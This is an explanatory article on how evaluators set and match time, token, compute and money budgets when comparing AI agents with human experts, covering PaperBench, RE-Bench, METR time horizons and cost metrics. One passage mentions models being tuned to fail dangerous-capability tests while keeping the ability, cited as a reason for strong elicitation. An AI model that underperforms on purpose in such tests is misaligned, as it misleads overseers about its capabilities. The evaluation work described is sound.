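# Matching time and resource budgets between AI agents and human baselines

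## Human baselines and the budgets that define them

Researchers judge how good AI agents are at technical work by giving the same task to agents and paid human experts, and which side does better can depend on the time allowed. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), both had to rebuild the experiments of published machine-learning papers from scratch. OpenAI's o1 led in the early hours, but people with doctoral training in the field led after 24 hours.

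Both parts of that result are sound. The model wrote a lot of code in the first hour, after which its score hardly changed. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were reading the paper, but kept improving. An evaluator who ended the test at six hours would have reported a win for the agent. A budget is the limit evaluators set on a resource, such as time, in one attempt. People and agents also use several other resources.

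### Agents and scaffolds

A language model by itself takes in and produces text as tokens, small units that are often a word or part of a word. An agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act in steps, called a scaffold (or, by some developers, a harness). In the simplest scaffold used in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the model writes one command, the scaffold runs it on a computer and returns the output, and the model reads that output and writes the next command. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a usage limit. A more elaborate scaffold from the same team has the model propose six commands at every step and rate each of them twice before the scaffold runs the best one, so each action uses many more tokens.

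A model's score depends on its scaffold. Starace and colleagues tested a scaffold that prevented models from ending their runs early and prompted them to work piece by piece. Scores rose for o1 and o3-mini, two OpenAI models, and fell for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A different scaffold might therefore have reversed the ranking of the same models.

### Baseliners and the tasks they attempt

A baseliner is a person whom evaluators recruit to attempt a task, and the human baseline is the measured performance of such people, which then serves as the yardstick for the agent. Four task suites supply much of the evidence on software and machine-learning research:

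- RE-Bench, launched in 2024, has seven open-ended machine-learning engineering problems of about eight hours each. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), the top AI systems scored four times as high as experts on a two-hour budget and half as high at 32 hours.
- The time-horizon suite of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, combines RE-Bench with HCAST (a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks) and a set of very short tasks. METR uses it to estimate an agent's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent has a stated chance of success, usually 50%.
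- PaperBench asks for replications of 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference of 2024.
- TasteVal, by Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, has eight research tasks in which a person or a model designs the experiments and a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, carries them out. The best model tested reached the experts' level with less than half of their computing time.

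Kwa and colleagues, most of them at METR, drew on more than 800 human attempts at tasks in these suites, totalling 2,529 hours. The baseliners averaged about five years of relevant experience. On the HCAST tasks, they worked in the same computing environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and they earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others.

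Evaluators must then decide how to turn these attempts into one baseline. For HCAST, Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean of the successful times, which a few very slow attempts distort less than they would the arithmetic mean. Starace and colleagues took the best of three attempts on each paper, and Jaffe and Sherburn took the best attempt among at least two experts per task. An agent that beats the average expert may still lose to the best of three, so "human level" means little unless the evaluator names the statistic. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that current methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and models, although developers and researchers often describe models as "super-human".

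### Running and scoring an attempt

The agent or human baseliner starts each attempt with written instructions, a computer with the files the task needs, and a set of limits. The attempt ends when they submit or when a budget runs out. For many tasks, a program then checks whether the answer is right and scores it pass or fail. Other tasks have a continuous score, such as the running time of a piece of code or the error rate of a trained model.

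PaperBench builds a continuous score out of many small verdicts. Each paper has a rubric, a tree of requirements whose lowest branches are single criteria, and a language model acting as judge marks each criterion as met or unmet. The final score is the weighted share of criteria met. TasteVal rescales raw results against two fixed points, a deliberately weak submission and the best human attempt:

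rescaled score = (candidate's score − weak score) ÷ (expert's score − weak score)

A candidate halfway between the two points gets 0.5, one that equals the expert gets 1, and anything above 1 beats the expert.

Converting a continuous score to pass or fail requires a threshold, which often depends on the human time budget. METR's HCAST baseliners worked towards a target score as fast as they could. On RE-Bench, baseliners instead had eight hours to score as high as possible, and Kwa and colleagues set the threshold at the average score of people who had worked between seven and nine hours. If those people had worked for sixteen hours, the threshold would presumably be higher and fewer agent runs would meet it, even with the same agents.

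### What people and agents spend

An evaluator can match people and agents on seven resources: wall-clock time, working time, tokens, experiment compute, tools and information, the number of attempts, and money. One unit of any of these is rarely equivalent for a person and an agent.

Wall-clock time is the time elapsed from start to finish, including waiting and idle time. TasteVal gives both agents and humans 120 hours (five days) of it. An agent can work for all five days, but a person has to sleep. For the same reason, Kwa and colleagues count a month of human work as 167 hours, although a calendar month has about 730. Yet agents also spend much of their elapsed time waiting. In the four-day campaign behind *Athanor* (2026), a system in which agents research how to refine already-trained models, the agents spent 3.6% of their session time reasoning and 87% waiting for jobs to finish.

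Agents also leave time unused. A language model has no internal clock and can only infer the time from what it reads. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to keep working for a stated period. On the longest request for each task, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 stopped early in 89% of runs, at a median of 0.3 times the period requested. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra kept much closer to the requested time, but in 14 of 158 reviewed runs it appeared to finish and then slept. A time limit therefore sets only the maximum time an agent can work, and an agent given ten hours may have worked for three.

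Working time is the hours a person actively spends on the task, which may be spread over weeks. The PaperBench participants worked part-time within a four-week window and logged their hours. Their logs included hours when their machines ran experiments unattended, such as overnight, so a "48-hour" human result in that study represents less than 48 hours of working time.

People also spend part of their working time on things other than solving the task. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baseliner attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. Agents have much less of this overhead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer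 actions, often writing code in one go and needing to look up less. According to the same page, a two-hour time horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the agent ran.

A short time limit can be enough to make a human baseline fail. In *VeriWeb* (2025), a test of searching the web for information, people had 12 minutes per task, roughly what the agents typically needed. They completed none of the tasks, although human annotators had written all the correct answers. Other evaluations openly use unequal times for agents and humans. *BixBench3* (2026) describes a software suite, SWE-Marathon, that gives agents 2 to 10 hours for projects that would take human experts an estimated 40 to 400 hours.

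Tokens have no human equivalent, since nobody counts the words a baseliner reads or thinks. They are also an uneven unit for comparing agents. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which compared seven models on long research tasks, average use per task ranged from 3.2 million tokens for GPT-5.5 to 29.4 million for GLM. Much of an agent's total can be rereading, because the scaffold resends the record of earlier steps to the model at each new step. The Athanor agents read 4.5 billion tokens from a stored copy of earlier text, compared with 29.8 million newly written to it, so whether a budget counts rereading can change the figure a hundredfold.

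Experiment compute is the processor time spent on training runs and tests within the task, not the compute that runs the agent's own model. TasteVal allows 40 hours on one H100, a graphics processor that Nvidia makes for data centres, and counts only the time the processor is busy. A person can therefore think for a day without using any of this budget, and a model can generate any number of tokens within the 120 hours. Using forty processors for one hour is not equivalent to using one processor for 40 hours, although the total is the same. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a longer run on one processor allows more rounds of learning from results, whereas a larger cluster allows more experiments in each round.

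Tools and information are harder to quantify. Starace and colleagues let their human participants use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, while Jaffe and Sherburn barred AI help with designing experiments and interpreting results but paid each expert to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. A model has wide general knowledge from its training but usually no knowledge of the particular project. People differ just as much in how well they know a project. When METR gave outside contractors a handful of issues from one of its own code repositories, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and one five-minute fix took a contractor 81 minutes. An hour of "human time" therefore represents much less work from a newcomer than from an insider, and METR says its time estimates are closer to a newcomer's.

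Agents have an advantage in the number of attempts because an evaluator can start many copies of an agent at once, with no shared memory. METR and the TasteVal team each ran six copies per task. A person who tries a task a second time already knows it, so a fresh human attempt requires another qualified person, and recruiting one can take weeks.

In TasteVal, the best model and the human experts had the same processor and wall-clock limits, but an average run cost $282 for the model, covering tokens and processor time, and $9,123 for an expert, mostly in salary. The human run was therefore about 32 times as expensive. Pay also affects how hard people try. Kwa and colleagues found that their payment scheme gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. METR (2026) has proposed money as the common unit because labour, tokens and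 experiment compute all have a price. It illustrated the idea with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible, where a further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

### Who relies on the comparisons

Developers of the most capable models publish safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities and the precautions to take when a model acquires one. These capabilities include automating AI research, because it could lead to new systems being developed faster than anyone can assess them. Starace and colleagues proposed PaperBench as a possible measure of this capability for the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For this use, giving the agent too small a budget is more dangerous than giving it too large a budget, because it can make a model appear safely below a threshold that it would cross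 with another day of running time.

Extrapolating their trend, Kwa and colleagues estimated that agents would reach a time horizon of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Jaffe and Sherburn put their own growth rate into an existing forecasting model, which moved its median date for superintelligent AI from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. Their measure divides the computing time an expert needs by the time a model needs for the same score, and they caution that it holds only for one set of tasks, one compute budget, one coding agent and one group of experts. Changing any of these could alter the growth rate and therefore the forecast date.

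Employers choosing between people and agents need to know the full cost of a finished piece of work. For an agent, that includes failed runs and the time someone spends checking the output. In METR's trial on its own repository, the maintainers took an average of three and a half minutes to review a submission. If a maintainer could fix an issue in five minutes, a review of that length would use up most of the time saved, even before counting the agent's own costs. Easier issues were generally quicker to review, however.

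## Deciding what the comparison must show

A developer checking whether a model has crossed a safety threshold needs a different budget from an employer deciding whom to pay, even if both test the same agent on the same task. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to decide on their purpose before developing or running a test, because every later decision depends on it. The network formally excludes agents from this guidance but notes that many of the same practices apply to them.

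Someone who reports that an agent matches or beats people may be making any of four claims:

- Capability: the agent can do the task at all.
- Parity: the agent does the task as well as people under the same conditions.
- Cost: the agent does the task for less money.
- Speed: the agent does the task sooner.

A claim about an agent's capability requires a generous agent budget. An agent that fails after one hour might have succeeded after ten, so failure is good evidence of inability only if more time or tokens would not have helped. Human results show that the task is possible and how hard it is, but the human budget need not equal the agent's. METR's time horizons support capability claims. METR runs each agent up to a token and time limit, then checks whether it had enough tokens, and does not cap its spending at the cost of a human attempt.

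A claim that an agent can do a task also needs a success rate. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but it would not have reliably completed every two-hour job. METR (2026) warns that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. A dangerous capability, however, may be unacceptable even at a success rate of 10%.

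A claim that an agent performs on par with humans needs matched budgets, and the evaluator has to say which resource is matched. Giving each side eight hours is a different test from giving each side $2,000, and an agent may pass one and fail the other. Both sides also need the same instructions and scoring rule.

Evaluators can test a cost claim by giving agents and humans the same amount of money and comparing their scores, or by fixing a score and comparing what each side spends to reach it. To test a speed claim, they should start both sides together and compare either their scores at a deadline or the times at which they reach a set score, measuring wall-clock time rather than working time. METR does not report how long agents take on its tasks, because this varies greatly with the agent's set-up and the company that runs the model. Its time horizons therefore cannot support a speed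 claim, and anyone who makes one should state the agent's set-up and the company that ran the model.

### Matched budgets or the agent's ceiling

Evaluators who look for dangerous capabilities have little use for matched budgets, since a person who misuses a model will not limit it to the hours or money that an expert had in the human baseline. These evaluators want to know the best the agent can do with any plausible amount of help. Elicitation means using prompts, tools, settings or further training to get a model to perform at a chosen level. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* argues for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities, so that evaluators don't underestimate them.

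In March 2024, METR published guidelines that gave three reasons for measuring the most a model can do. Someone who steals a model or downloads an openly released one can train it further. If many people use a model, some may find better prompts and tools than the evaluators did. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the tests while keeping the ability they measure, and active elicitation makes this harder. METR therefore advised evaluators to use the best available scaffold and to treat a run that ended early because of a wrong token or time limit as an error to fix. They could rerun the task, continue from the point of failure or count the run as a success. METR described its advice as informed guesswork that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation.

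Even a test of an agent's maximum capability can limit the agent's budget. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for AI requires signatories to use elicitation that matches both the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. An evaluator worried about a small criminal group therefore does not need to test a budget that only a state could afford.

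Evaluators who compare human and agent labour want equal terms. When METR proposed the expenditure horizon in July 2026, it argued that a laboratory choosing between the two needs to know what each returns for the money. A performance ceiling does not show this, and sometimes there is no ceiling to find. METR quotes Kapoor and colleagues on AlphaCode, a system that writes programs, whose accuracy rose from close to zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. An evaluator could keep improving such a score by spending more. Equal terms also rule out some repairs that the 2024 guidelines allow, because an employer does not count a job as done when a contractor misreads the instructions and fails.

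METR has thus argued for both approaches, each for a purpose it suits. A test meant to show that a model is safe must measure the agent's ceiling. Even if an agent loses to an expert when each has $2,000, an attacker who spends $20,000 on the agent may still succeed. A test meant to guide hiring, or to predict how far agents will speed up research, must compare agents and humans on equal terms. Results become misleading when someone uses them for the other purpose, for example by announcing that an agent "matches experts" when it had ten times their budget and a scaffold that engineers had tuned for weeks.

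The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders in every comparison, whatever its purpose, but says that how strictly to standardise prompts and settings should depend on the purpose. It also warns against tuning prompts and settings on the test items used for the final result, because the score may then overstate what the model can do elsewhere.

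Sometimes the choice of approach makes no difference. METR points out that an unspecified agent budget matters little if the agent stops improving at a cost well below that of human labour, because a larger budget would not change its score. The budget does matter if the agent is still improving when it costs about as much as human labour. Evaluators therefore need to know how scores change with spending to tell whether they have to choose an approach.

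### Score curves

METR formalized the subject in July 2026 using two functions. s_A(x) is the score an agent reaches after spending x, and s_H(x) is the score people reach after spending x. Spending can be measured in money, time or tokens, but a comparison needs the same unit for both sides. Ideally, x includes every cost, such as experiments as well as wages and tokens.

The following figures are invented. Suppose that an agent and people attempt the same task at three budgets, with scores out of 100:

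| Budget | Agent's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 30 | 10 |
| $2,000 | 40 | 35 |
| $8,000 | 45 | 70 |

The agent leads at first and people overtake it, as in PaperBench and RE-Bench. METR considers this a good description of current agents. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain the pattern by comparing research to picking apples. A robot picks the low apples faster than a person can, but it cannot reach the high ones. In their model,

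apples remaining = λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. If only the agent works, x_H is zero and the share of apples remaining never falls below 1 − λ, however large x_A is. When people work alone, that share keeps falling towards zero, so they eventually overtake the agent even if λ·r_A is greater than r_H and the agent leads at first.

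Running an agent twice produces less than twice the progress, because the second run looks for the same easy improvements as the first. An agent that matches one person working for a week therefore does not match two people when a second copy joins it. An agent will also find less to improve if it starts with code that other agents have already improved, so a claim about an optimisation task should say who had worked on the starting version.

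The model is a simplification that assumes agents cannot reach some improvements and people do not direct their search towards promising places. Cunningham and Shetty's estimates of agents' reach in March 2026 are also rough, at about a week of professional labour in one passage and about a month in another.

### What each metric measures

Most evaluators choose a budget and report the score at that budget, which METR calls the score at fixed expenditure. In the invented example, the agent leads by 20 points at $500 and trails by 25 at $8,000. One score is enough if the curves have flattened by the chosen budget, but if they are still rising, a different budget could reverse the result.

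The plateau score is the score beyond which further spending adds very little, and it suits claims about capability. The agent gains only 5 points from its last $6,000, so an evaluator might reasonably take 45 as its plateau. People gain 35 points from the same $6,000, so they have no plateau within the measured range and the metric is undefined for them.

Human-equivalent expenditure is the amount that people would have to spend to match the agent's score:

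human-equivalent expenditure = s_H⁻¹(s_A(x))

The function s_H⁻¹ gives the smallest budget at which people reach a given score. The agent scores 40 for $2,000. People score 35 at $2,000 and 70 at $8,000, so by linear interpolation they need another 5/35 of $6,000, or about $860, to reach 40. The agent's $2,000 result is therefore equivalent to about $2,860 of human effort. When the budget is measured in time, METR calls this equivalent a continuous time horizon. Because it keeps the full score instead of reducing each task to a pass or fail, as the ordinary time horizon does, it needs fewer runs to show a difference between models.

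However, this metric requires the whole human curve, and adding points to that curve means paying for more attempts. If the agent scores higher than any person did, no measured human budget corresponds to its result and the metric is undefined. The metric is also unreliable where the human curve is nearly flat, because a one-point difference in score can then correspond to a difference of thousands of dollars in human budget.

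The expenditure horizon is the largest common budget at which the agent still scores at least as well as people:

expenditure horizon = sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

Here, "sup" (supremum) means the upper end of the range of budgets that meet the condition. The agent is 5 points ahead at $2,000 and 25 behind at $8,000, so the gap changes by 30 points over $6,000. The 5-point lead disappears a sixth of the way through that range, at $3,000.

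That figure depends on how the evaluator joins the points. METR notes that many studies find scores rising roughly with the logarithm of spending. If both curves did so here, they would cross at about $2,520, so another measurement near the expected crossing would be useful. METR also warns that the horizon is unstable when the curves have similar slopes. With the figures in the table, changing people's score at $2,000 by 3 points either way moves the crossing to about $2,440 or $3,450. If the agent scored 65 at $8,000 instead of 45, the same change would move it to about $3,710 or $5,690, a range roughly twice as wide. In METR's first real use of the metric, on the NanoGPT speedrun, the horizons of $0 to $3,300 depended heavily on the assumed cost of human progress. The metric can also hide a loss, because an agent that led at $500, trailed at $2,000 and led again until $8,000 would still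 have an expenditure horizon of $8,000.

Relative cost at a fixed score divides what people spend to reach a target by what the agent spends:

relative cost = s_H⁻¹(target) ÷ s_A⁻¹(target)

A ratio above 1 means that the agent is cheaper. In the example, the ratio is 3.4 at a score of 30, about 1.4 at 40 and less than 0.5 at 45. It is undefined at 70 because the agent never reaches that score. An evaluator who reports only one ratio can therefore make the agent look cheap or expensive by choosing the target score. Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal measure is a ratio of this kind, but it uses computing time instead of money.

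Relative cost is the most useful of these metrics when agents lead at every budget. Suppose a newer agent scored 50, 75 and 90 at the three budgets. The expenditure horizon would have no finite value, because the curves would never cross. Human-equivalent expenditure would be undefined from $2,000 upwards, because no person scored above 70. But people would need about $4,570 to reach the 50 points this agent gets for $500, so the agent would be about nine times cheaper at that score. METR expects agents to lead at every budget eventually, and suggests that evaluators then describe agents' work as they now describe human research, for example by the dollars needed for each 1% gain in efficiency.

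### Three headlines from the same data

The original invented figures support three true headlines:

- "Agent scores three times as high as people" ($500 each).
- "People beat agent by 25 points" ($8,000 each).
- "Agent does $2,860 of human work for $2,000" (equal scores).

Readers who saw only one of these headlines would get very different impressions depending on which one they saw. The headlines are consistent once each includes its budget. None of them supports a conclusion about speed, because the data contain no times.

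Which headline matters to a buyer depends on what a better score is worth. A simple version of METR's method for weighing score against spending works here. If each point is worth $100 to the buyer, the best of the six results is the agent's at $500, whose 30 points are worth $3,000, for a net gain of $2,500. If each point is worth $300, the best is the human result at $8,000, with a net gain of $13,000, compared with $10,000 for the agent's best. The human result becomes the better choice above $200 a point. The buyer might do better still by combining the two. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, the cheapest plan is to spend on the agent first and switch to people when the agent's returns fall to the same level as theirs.

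### One long run or several short ones

Evaluators can measure a score curve in two ways. They can give the agent an $8,000 budget, save its work at intervals and score each saved version. Or they can start separate runs with limits of $500, $2,000 and $8,000 and tell the agent the limit each time. METR warns that the two methods are not comparable unless a run depends only on what has already happened, not on what the agent expects, such as how much budget remains or how the evaluator will score the work.

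People plan their work around the time they have. A contractor with two weeks may spend the first two days reading and building tests, and have no working solution by the end of them. Given only two days, the same contractor would probably start on a rough solution within hours. Taking the two-day score from the two-week attempt would therefore understate what people can do in two days. Extending a two-day attempt to two weeks can likewise understate what people can do in two weeks, because the contractor may be stuck with a quick design that cannot be improved much.

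The same could happen with an agent. In the invented example, an agent that knew it had $8,000 might have scored only 12 after the first $500, and its lead over people at that budget would have shrunk from 20 points to 2. METR says it is unclear how large this effect is in practice, but recommends telling both people and agents their budget and the scoring rule. A single notice at the start may not be enough for an agent, since models track time poorly. METR's 2024 guidelines suggest a scaffold that shows the agent how many tokens remain. They also class an agent's knowingly choosing a strategy that is too slow for its budget as a correctable fault.

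Separate runs cost more than a single long one. For the agent in the example, three separate runs would cost $10,500, compared with $8,000 for one long run. The difference is greater for people, because each budget needs a new recruit. Taking the human curve from a few long attempts and the agent's curve from separate runs would save money, but it would favour the agent at low budgets, because the agent works to a short deadline while the people are still preparing for a long project.

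All the points on a long run's curve also come from one attempt, so a bad early decision lowers every later score, and the evaluator cannot tell bad luck from a real limit. Evaluators often plot the best score so far, which never gets worse, so random variation looks like progress. When METR rescored the saved solutions from its NanoGPT runs, the apparent gains of two models disappeared. An evaluator who can run only long human attempts should base any parity claim on the final budget, the one both sides knew about, and treat the earlier points as a rough guide to where the curves might cross.

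## Setting time limits for people and agents

Evaluators can build time into a comparison in two ways. With a fixed clock, as in RE-Bench, everyone works for the same number of hours and the evaluator compares their scores. This measures the human score at one chosen time, s_H(x). With timing to completion, as in HCAST, people work towards a chosen score as fast as they can and the evaluator records how long they take, which gives s_H⁻¹ at that score. METR's time horizons combine results from both benchmarks.

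### A fixed clock or timing to completion

Some tasks have no natural end because a slightly better result may always be possible, so a fixed time limit suits them. In one of RE-Bench's seven tasks, for example, people try to make a script for fine-tuning a language model run as fast as possible. In another, they receive a model with scrambled word representations and restore as much of its performance as they can. The eight hours that Kwa and colleagues assign to every RE-Bench task are the length of the attempt, not a measured completion time. METR researcher David Rein told Filan in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that machine-learning engineers need roughly eight hours to do "decently well" on these tasks.

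The pass mark for agents is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Many of those people score below it, about half if their scores are spread evenly around the average. In that case, an agent that passes in half of its runs is roughly level with a typical member of the group. The average also leaves out anyone who stopped after five hours, whether they had given up or were satisfied with their result.

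Timing to completion suits tasks with a right answer or an agreed standard. HCAST baseliners earned bonuses for speed, so they had good reason to stop as soon as they reached the target. Their times therefore don't measure how much better they could have done with another hour. Agents' runs aren't scored on speed, and a run counts as a success if the agent reaches the target at any point before it hits its limits. Since this produces a success rate for agents rather than a time, an evaluator who wants to compare their speed with that of humans has to time the agents as well.

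Evaluators must also decide when the timer starts. On HCAST, it runs while people read the instructions. The usual set-up adds seconds or even tens of seconds to every attempt. This is negligible on an eight-hour task, but it would have badly distorted the results for METR's shortest tasks, which take between 1 and 30 seconds. Kwa and colleagues therefore built a separate web application for those tasks, with a timer that starts after the general instructions and stops when the person chooses an answer.

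The time people take to complete the same task varies widely. METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, which it approximated as the geometric mean of several attempts. A two-hour task might take one qualified person 40 minutes and another six hours. If METR's model of this variation is right, averaging four successful attempts narrows the factor to about 1.6.

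Giving everyone a fixed amount of time makes the cost of a baseline easier to predict, since ten people working for eight hours each cost 80 hours of pay. It also gives every person a score. When a test instead measures how long people take to reach a target, anyone who never reaches it has no completion time, and METR leaves such attempts out of its task times. An evaluator who saves everyone's work each hour during a fixed-time test can later work out when each person passed a given score. Those times may be longer than if people had been racing to reach that score, because nobody had a reason to hurry.

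### PaperBench's human comparison

PaperBench set a much longer and looser time limit than RE-Bench. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who held or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning, from universities such as Berkeley, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon. Each had passed a CV review and a technical test. The participants attempted four of the 20 papers, making three independent attempts at each. The evaluators matched participants to the papers that the participants felt most confident about replicating.

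After the first of four weeks, the evaluators graded all three attempts at each paper and let only the best one continue. The later part of the human curve therefore represents one person per paper, the one with the best attempt after the first week. The evaluators used the participants' timesheets to identify which version of the work to grade for a given number of hours.

OpenAI's o1 ran for 36 hours in a scaffold that prevented it from stopping early. The evaluators saved its work every hour and graded the versions from hours 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36. People were ahead after 24 hours, but the exact time they overtook o1 depends on how one estimates its scores between hours 12 and 36. This matters little because o1's score changed so little over time. On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. These averages exclude the fourth paper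 because its human attempt ended at 24 hours.

The people and the agents were each supposed to use one A10, an Nvidia graphics processor. Because of a shortage, four of the human attempts used an A100, which may have let those people work somewhat faster. Starace and colleagues ran every finished submission on an A10 and expected the hardware difference to have an insignificant effect on scores. That seems reasonable given a lead of nearly 15 points. In the main experiment, the agents' final scripts ran for only 5.5 minutes on average, so a slow processor probably didn't hold the agents back.

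A bigger problem is that the study measured time differently for o1 and for people. It counted all elapsed time for o1, but for people it counted only the time when they were working or an experiment was running. o1 finished its 36 hours in a day and a half. If people spread their 48 hours evenly over four weeks, they took two weeks to reach hour 24. The study therefore shows that people got more out of 48 logged hours than o1 got out of 36 hours of running time, but not that they would have produced a better replication by a given date. For a deadline a few days away, o1 might well have been the better choice.

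### What newer agents do with more time

The PaperBench comparison is now a historical result. It dates from 2025 and used a version of o1 from December 2024. On RE-Bench, Kwa and colleagues found that o1 reached the eight-hour human mark in only 7% of runs, and OpenAI's later o3 in 40%. In March 2026, METR (2026) published success rates for two newer Anthropic models on the RE-Bench tasks in its current suite:

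| RE-Bench task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a small language model into a chatbot | 0% | 100% |
| Get an older model to solve programming problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the best settings for a large training run from small ones | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a model with scrambled word representations | 50% | 100% |

The suite has a fifth RE-Bench task, which Opus 4.5 already passed every time. These tasks are public, so they could have been in a model's training data, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR also notes that Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at optimisation, which RE-Bench tests.

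The eight-hour mark can therefore no longer distinguish between the strongest agents. A success rate of 100% also does not show how far above the human average the agent scored, or whether people given more time would have overtaken it. To find out, an evaluator would have to keep the raw scores and pay people to work for longer than eight hours.

Some newer agents keep up with people over several days, as the best model did within TasteVal's five-day limit. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but agents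 remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

The 24-hour point at which people overtook the agent in PaperBench is therefore a poor guide to current agents. People may still overtake current agents on long projects, particularly where no program can check the work, but evaluators have to measure when this happens for each agent and task.

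### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR combines fixed-clock and timed tasks into a single figure for each agent. Kwa and colleagues describe four steps:

1. Give each task a length, t. For a timed task, this is the geometric mean of the successful human times. For a RE-Bench task, it is eight hours.
2. Run the agent on each task several times and score every run as a pass or a fail. The original study used about eight runs per task.
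3. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the agent's time horizon, h.

The curve is a logistic function, which falls from nearly 100% for very short tasks to nearly zero for very long ones:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β·(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success, and β controls how steeply it falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The formula is easier to read when rearranged as odds:

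p ÷ (1 − p) = (h ÷ t)^β

If a task is as long as the agent's time horizon, the odds of success are 1 to 1, or a 50% chance. Suppose an agent has a two-hour time horizon and β is 1. A 30-minute task is a quarter as long as the horizon, so the odds of success are 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. An eight-hour task is four times as long as the horizon, so the odds are 1 to 4, or a 20% chance. This agent's 80% time horizon is therefore 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that real agents' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

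Many tasks are similar, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an agent that can do one can often do the others. To reduce the influence of these task families, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so nine similar tasks count as much as three unrelated ones. To estimate the uncertainty, it repeats the fit thousands of times on random samples of the families, tasks and runs. In January, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. In March, a correction to the fitting method lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

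### Why a time horizon compares no budgets

The only time in the formula is t, which is how long successful people took to complete the task. It is not a human time limit, because nobody stopped the baseliners after t hours to see what they had achieved. The agent's running time does not appear in the formula, so an agent that solves a two-hour task in ten minutes gets the same credit as one that takes five hours, as long as both stay within METR's limits on time and tokens.

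An agent with a two-hour horizon is therefore not necessarily as good as a person given two hours. Kwa and colleagues fitted the same curve to their human baseliners, whom they paid for up to eight hours per task. They expected a human time horizon of about eight hours but got about an hour and a half. They consider this figure artificially low, partly because their payment scheme encouraged people to give up early, and warn against comparing it directly with an agent's horizon.

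In a clarification published by METR, one of the main authors describes a time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. "Serial" means that each step depends on earlier ones. According to METR, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them all in an hour. Debugging a complex system can be a long task, because each repair may reveal a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

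However, a task's length does not always reflect its difficulty. Filan points out that people who know how to solve a certain kind of differential equation may do so as quickly as others multiply two two-digit numbers, though far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to separate the length of a task from the expertise it requires. Models already answer very hard exam questions but fail at much more ordinary jobs, and he thinks length is closer to the number of actions a job involves.

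Even for agents, tasks do not get steadily harder as the time humans need for them increases. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming this steady relationship. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks hardly became harder for the models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

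A time horizon also does not measure speed. METR finds that agents are several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, but running the same agent on a faster service would shorten its running time without changing its time horizon.

### How few long tasks have measured times

METR's method needs tasks near the limit of what the agent can do, but human times are scarcest for those tasks. In the suite that METR introduced in January 2026, 31 of 228 tasks take an estimated eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. The previous suite had 14 such tasks, six of them with measured times.

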